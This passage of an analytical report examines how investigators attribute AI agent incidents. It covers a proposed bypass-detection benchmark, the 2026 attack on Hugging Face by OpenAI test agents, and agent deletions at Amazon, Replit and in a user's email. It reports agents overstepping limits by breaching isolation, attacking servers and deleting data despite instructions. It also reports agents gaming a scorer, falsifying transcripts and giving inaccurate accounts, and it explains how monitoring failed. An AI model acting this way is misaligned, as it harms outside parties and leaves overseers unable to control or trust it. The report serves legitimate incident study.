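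Planting a fault can also leave traces that make it easy to detect. *CatchBench* accepts planted faults only if they match a documented kind of failure, no trivial rule detects them, the altered runs otherwise resemble normal ones, the labels don't depend on any detector, and people confirm that the faults are real. Neither of its two sets has met all five conditions. In one, the edits left a mark that a simple rule detected every time. For the proposed test, refused calls should appear in all four kinds of run. Otherwise an investigator could score well by reporting a bypass whenever the log contains a refusal.

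The bypass runs are the hardest to build. Designers can create a policy gap by deleting a rule, but they can't guarantee that a model will knowingly evade one. They could instruct the agent to get around caps and then remove that instruction from the record, but the agent's reasoning might not resemble that of a spontaneous evasion. Or they could collect spontaneous cases and check them by rerunning the tasks with clearer instructions, which would make the label probable but not certain. Using both methods would show whether the results depend on how the designers obtained the bypasses.

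The test would also have to be fairly large, because even rare false accusations matter to a shop that handles thousands of refunds. If an investigator made no false accusations on 300 independent records that don't establish a bypass, its true rate on such records could still be as high as about 1%.

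## What have investigations of real incidents established?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a benchmark, researchers plant the cause of a failure, but here investigators had to work it out from whatever records survived. Those records included the written reasoning of more than a thousand agents, far more evidence than the shop's single log line.

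### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent must use a specified flaw in a target program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

On 8 July, some agents found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared service that supplied software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Agents also reached the internet through the service and found exposed login credentials of Hugging Face users. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, running commands on its servers and copying private data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

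Two reports came out on 26 August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did and why. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI. A technical report by OpenAI covers the security failures and the company's response. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

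### A rule about method

Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions required each agent to use only the specified flaw and stated that any other approach would fail. The agents clearly received this rule, because they discussed it at length and put a great deal of effort into getting around it.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without using the flaw. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Much of their later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn how this scorer worked and how to fool it.

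OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents obtained the flags. The rule about method was only in the instructions, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting the flags. Their mistake in expecting a check was reasonable, though, because the benchmark's public code does penalize flags obtained by an unintended route. A reader pointed this out in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, as posted on the forum LessWrong.

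It is less clear whether the instructions forbade breaking into another company's servers. "Use only this flaw" rules out every other method, including theft, but "Other methods will fail" could simply describe the scoring, and an agent might treat a failed task as a risk worth taking. The exact wording would help, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt. ExploitGym's standard templates are public, but companies can adapt them, so they don't establish what instructions these agents received.

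The rule against internet access is easier to assess because software enforced it. OpenAI describes an agent that tried to reach the internet, was refused by the network controls, and then reached it through the package service. This sequence matches the second-tool history of order 17.

### What the agents knew

Wijk and colleagues had a model classify samples of 10 to 30 transcripts to find out whether agents understood that their conduct was unintended. They found strong evidence that agents often acknowledged this in their reasoning. They saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

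One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Stated reasoning is limited evidence, but these remarks suggest misbehavior by the agents that wrote them.

Some agents also acted on such judgments. One refused to join the attack because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked on the message board whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, but dropped the idea after a third agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system).

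The samples were small for such an important finding, and the researchers drew them from an early set of about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. If none of 30 random transcripts shows an agent believing the attack was allowed, up to about 10% of the agents in that set could still have believed it. For a sample of ten, the limit is about 26%. The evidence therefore supports a knowing bypass by many agents, but an investigator would have to read a particular agent's transcript to attribute one to that agent.

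### Requests from other agents

Wijk and colleagues say agents on the message board may have taken the requests and assignments they received from other agents as instructions. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official collaboration tool and believes the habit carried over to improvised channels. If an agent mistook another agent's request for a legitimate order, its failure was partly a misunderstanding.

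A model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and listed every motive they expressed. These are the most relevant ones:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
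| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labor. Even those agents may have known that the attack was out of scope, since an agent can follow an order it knows is improper. Source labels on the messages would have distinguished OpenAI's requests from those of agents with no authority to make them. The board did not reliably show who had written a message, because anyone could post under any name until some agents began signing their messages.

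The two reports also differ on the main motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues believe that most agents were seeking information about the scorer. Limited to one primary motive per agent, the model classified about 60% as seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as seeking solutions or transcripts. The researchers had no time to check these classifications carefully, and they found the two motives hard to separate.

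The agents broke the rule about method whichever motive they had, because both involve getting around it. The disagreement does matter for prevention, since keeping solutions off Hugging Face would remove only one of the two reasons to attack it.

### Tasks that nobody could solve

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). If both figures are right, models must have solved some tasks by a route that the instructions ruled out.

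The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Relative to their number, they came up about 47 times as often as other tasks. This strongly suggests that being stuck led agents to use the board. But agents with hard tasks may also have worked longer, and OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning. The published figures don't separate the effect of being stuck from the effect of working longer.

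An impossible task explains why an agent looked for another method, but not why it chose one it had described as out of scope instead of reporting that the task was impossible. It may have seen little point in reporting this if it expected only a failing score.

The agents also had no obvious way to alert a person. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so, and none that tried. One noted that there was no user to notify. A reporting channel would have made it easier to tell agents that saw no alternative from agents determined to cheat, though it would not have stopped the latter.

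### The safeguards that failed

Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI not to assess its safeguards, so the detailed evidence on enforcement comes mainly from OpenAI, the company responsible for it.

OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests in its products for this test, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The test also lacked the system prompts and automatic reviews of risky actions that OpenAI uses in production. Isolating the test environment therefore mattered more than usual, but the agents all shared a package service that had previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI monitored models' reasoning mainly in its internal coding work, not in research tests like this one.

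There were several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| around 26 May | an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting unauthorized internet access | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents using the package service as a message board | on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
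| 5 July | after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | a monitoring tool reported unusual activity in the research systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the message board was when they dealt with the outage. It also concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

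These admissions are credible because they reflect badly on OpenAI. Its claims about what would have prevented the attack need more caution. In one preliminary experiment, agents became more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when OpenAI used its production harness and system prompt. This counterfactual rerun is useful, but it changed the harness and the prompt together, so it doesn't show how much clearer instructions alone would have helped. OpenAI also doesn't say which model it tested.

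OpenAI adds that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its methods for finding this kind of behavior after studying the incident, so detecting the same incident is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one. METR describes a separate exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

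OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents combined. That description is hard to accept without qualification, because OpenAI's own timeline shows that agents had used message boards and reached the internet weeks earlier. In a letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), a US senator quoted an OpenAI employee as telling *Time* magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

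OpenAI also found a cause in its training. In one task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool to do it. It gained control of its test machine, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of behavior increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. The agents that knowingly broke the rules in July still misbehaved, but OpenAI had rewarded similar conduct before it left open the path they used.

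### How complete the transcripts were

Wijk and colleagues ended up with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and probably the right agent for another six.

The test worked because the message board was a second record of the same activity. The test also showed why the investigators needed more data than OpenAI first provided. When OpenAI ran a larger version of it on the earlier set of about 285 transcripts, it could trace only 25% of the messages about the attack.

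Most transcripts in the final set still lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some ended early. The missing parts might include the request that led an agent to join, or its doubts about whether it should. The researchers think they had a little over 90% of all the activity on the board.

The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against the exact times of 20 tool calls. The estimates are precise enough to show that the attack peaked on 11 July, but not always precise enough to show which of two agents had an idea first and which copied it.

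Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, but OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors receive.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, and the model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made serious errors, such as overlooking much of the data for one chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts.

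The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers found no specific instance of the model lying to them, but they could not rule it out.

A charitable reader is more likely to miss a knowing violation than to invent one, so this bias does little to weaken the finding that many agents knew their conduct was unintended. It matters more for the reassuring finding that agents rarely tried to hide their conduct from people, although they did try to deceive the scorer. The researchers warn that their searches could have missed stronger examples of deception.

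### The terms of the inquiry

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. The company set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. It could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report. They paraphrased some of the rest, which is a loss because a judgment about what an agent knew may depend on its exact words. They also could not run the main model, which ruled out a rerun with clearer instructions.

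Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized the small team, the narrow period and the use of a model involved in the attack. One argued that nobody should call the report independent because OpenAI could edit it and decide whether to invite the researchers back. That commenter praised the researchers' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the researchers return twice when their first data proved insufficient.

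Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The article calls for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that two US senators have also sent OpenAI questions.

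Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from the computing credits, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the report. They describe the company as very forthcoming and consider the inquiry a strong precedent. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their drafting and redaction decisions.

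The critics' case is strongest on the questions the inquiry left out. In July, METR had called for independent investigations into the causes of serious incidents, including the agents' underlying "motives" (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The agreement with OpenAI excluded three topics from that proposal: whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. OpenAI answers part of the last question, but no outsider has checked its answer. The agreement also didn't cover confirming OpenAI's report, which the researchers didn't see before publication.

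### An outage at Amazon

Smaller incidents have produced similar disagreements, usually with much less published evidence. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let the agent make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

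Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same result. In this report's terms, Amazon diagnosed an enforcement gap, while the newspaper emphasized the agent's decision.

Both accounts can be true, because the permission made the deletion possible and the agent chose to delete. Amazon's point that a person could have done the same damage doesn't show that a person given the same task would have done it.

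To test Amazon's diagnosis, an investigator would need to know which permissions were in force at the time and which the company had meant to grant. To judge the agent's part, they would need the engineer's instruction, the agent's exact input and any request for approval before the deletion. The agent's choice was a serious fault if the engineer asked only for a small repair, even if the permissions were wrong, but the agent would be much less to blame if the engineer saw and approved a plan to delete the environment.

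### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools. He reported that the agent had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no further changes. He concluded that it had ignored an explicit instruction, which would mean it bypassed a rule.

The agent seemed to confirm this, writing that it had panicked and violated Lemkin's instructions. But its account was not reliable, since it also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

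Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from those used by live applications. This change addresses an enforcement gap, regardless of why the agent deleted the data.

The most useful record would be the model's exact input just before the deletion. If it contained the ban on changes, the rule reached the agent. The command and the database address would show whether the agent had identified the data as live. Mistaking a live database for a test one is a different error from deleting data identified as customers' records, although it might still have broken the ban on changes.

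### The deleted email

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described the third case in February 2026. She had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she approved. It began deleting emails anyway and continued after she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop.

Yue said her inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation, and her instruction was lost. If so, the failure was an instruction lost on the way to the model, not a misreading or a bypass. But the agent later wrote that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This could be a true confession, or the agent may have repeated what Yue had just told it.

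The harness's records could settle the matter if they included the condensed conversation and the model's input for each deletion. If the summary omitted Yue's instruction, that would support her diagnosis for the first deletions. The later deletions need a separate check because her messages telling the agent to stop may have reached the model before it deleted more emails. In that case, the model did not follow instructions it had received, even if the first deletions happened because an instruction was lost.
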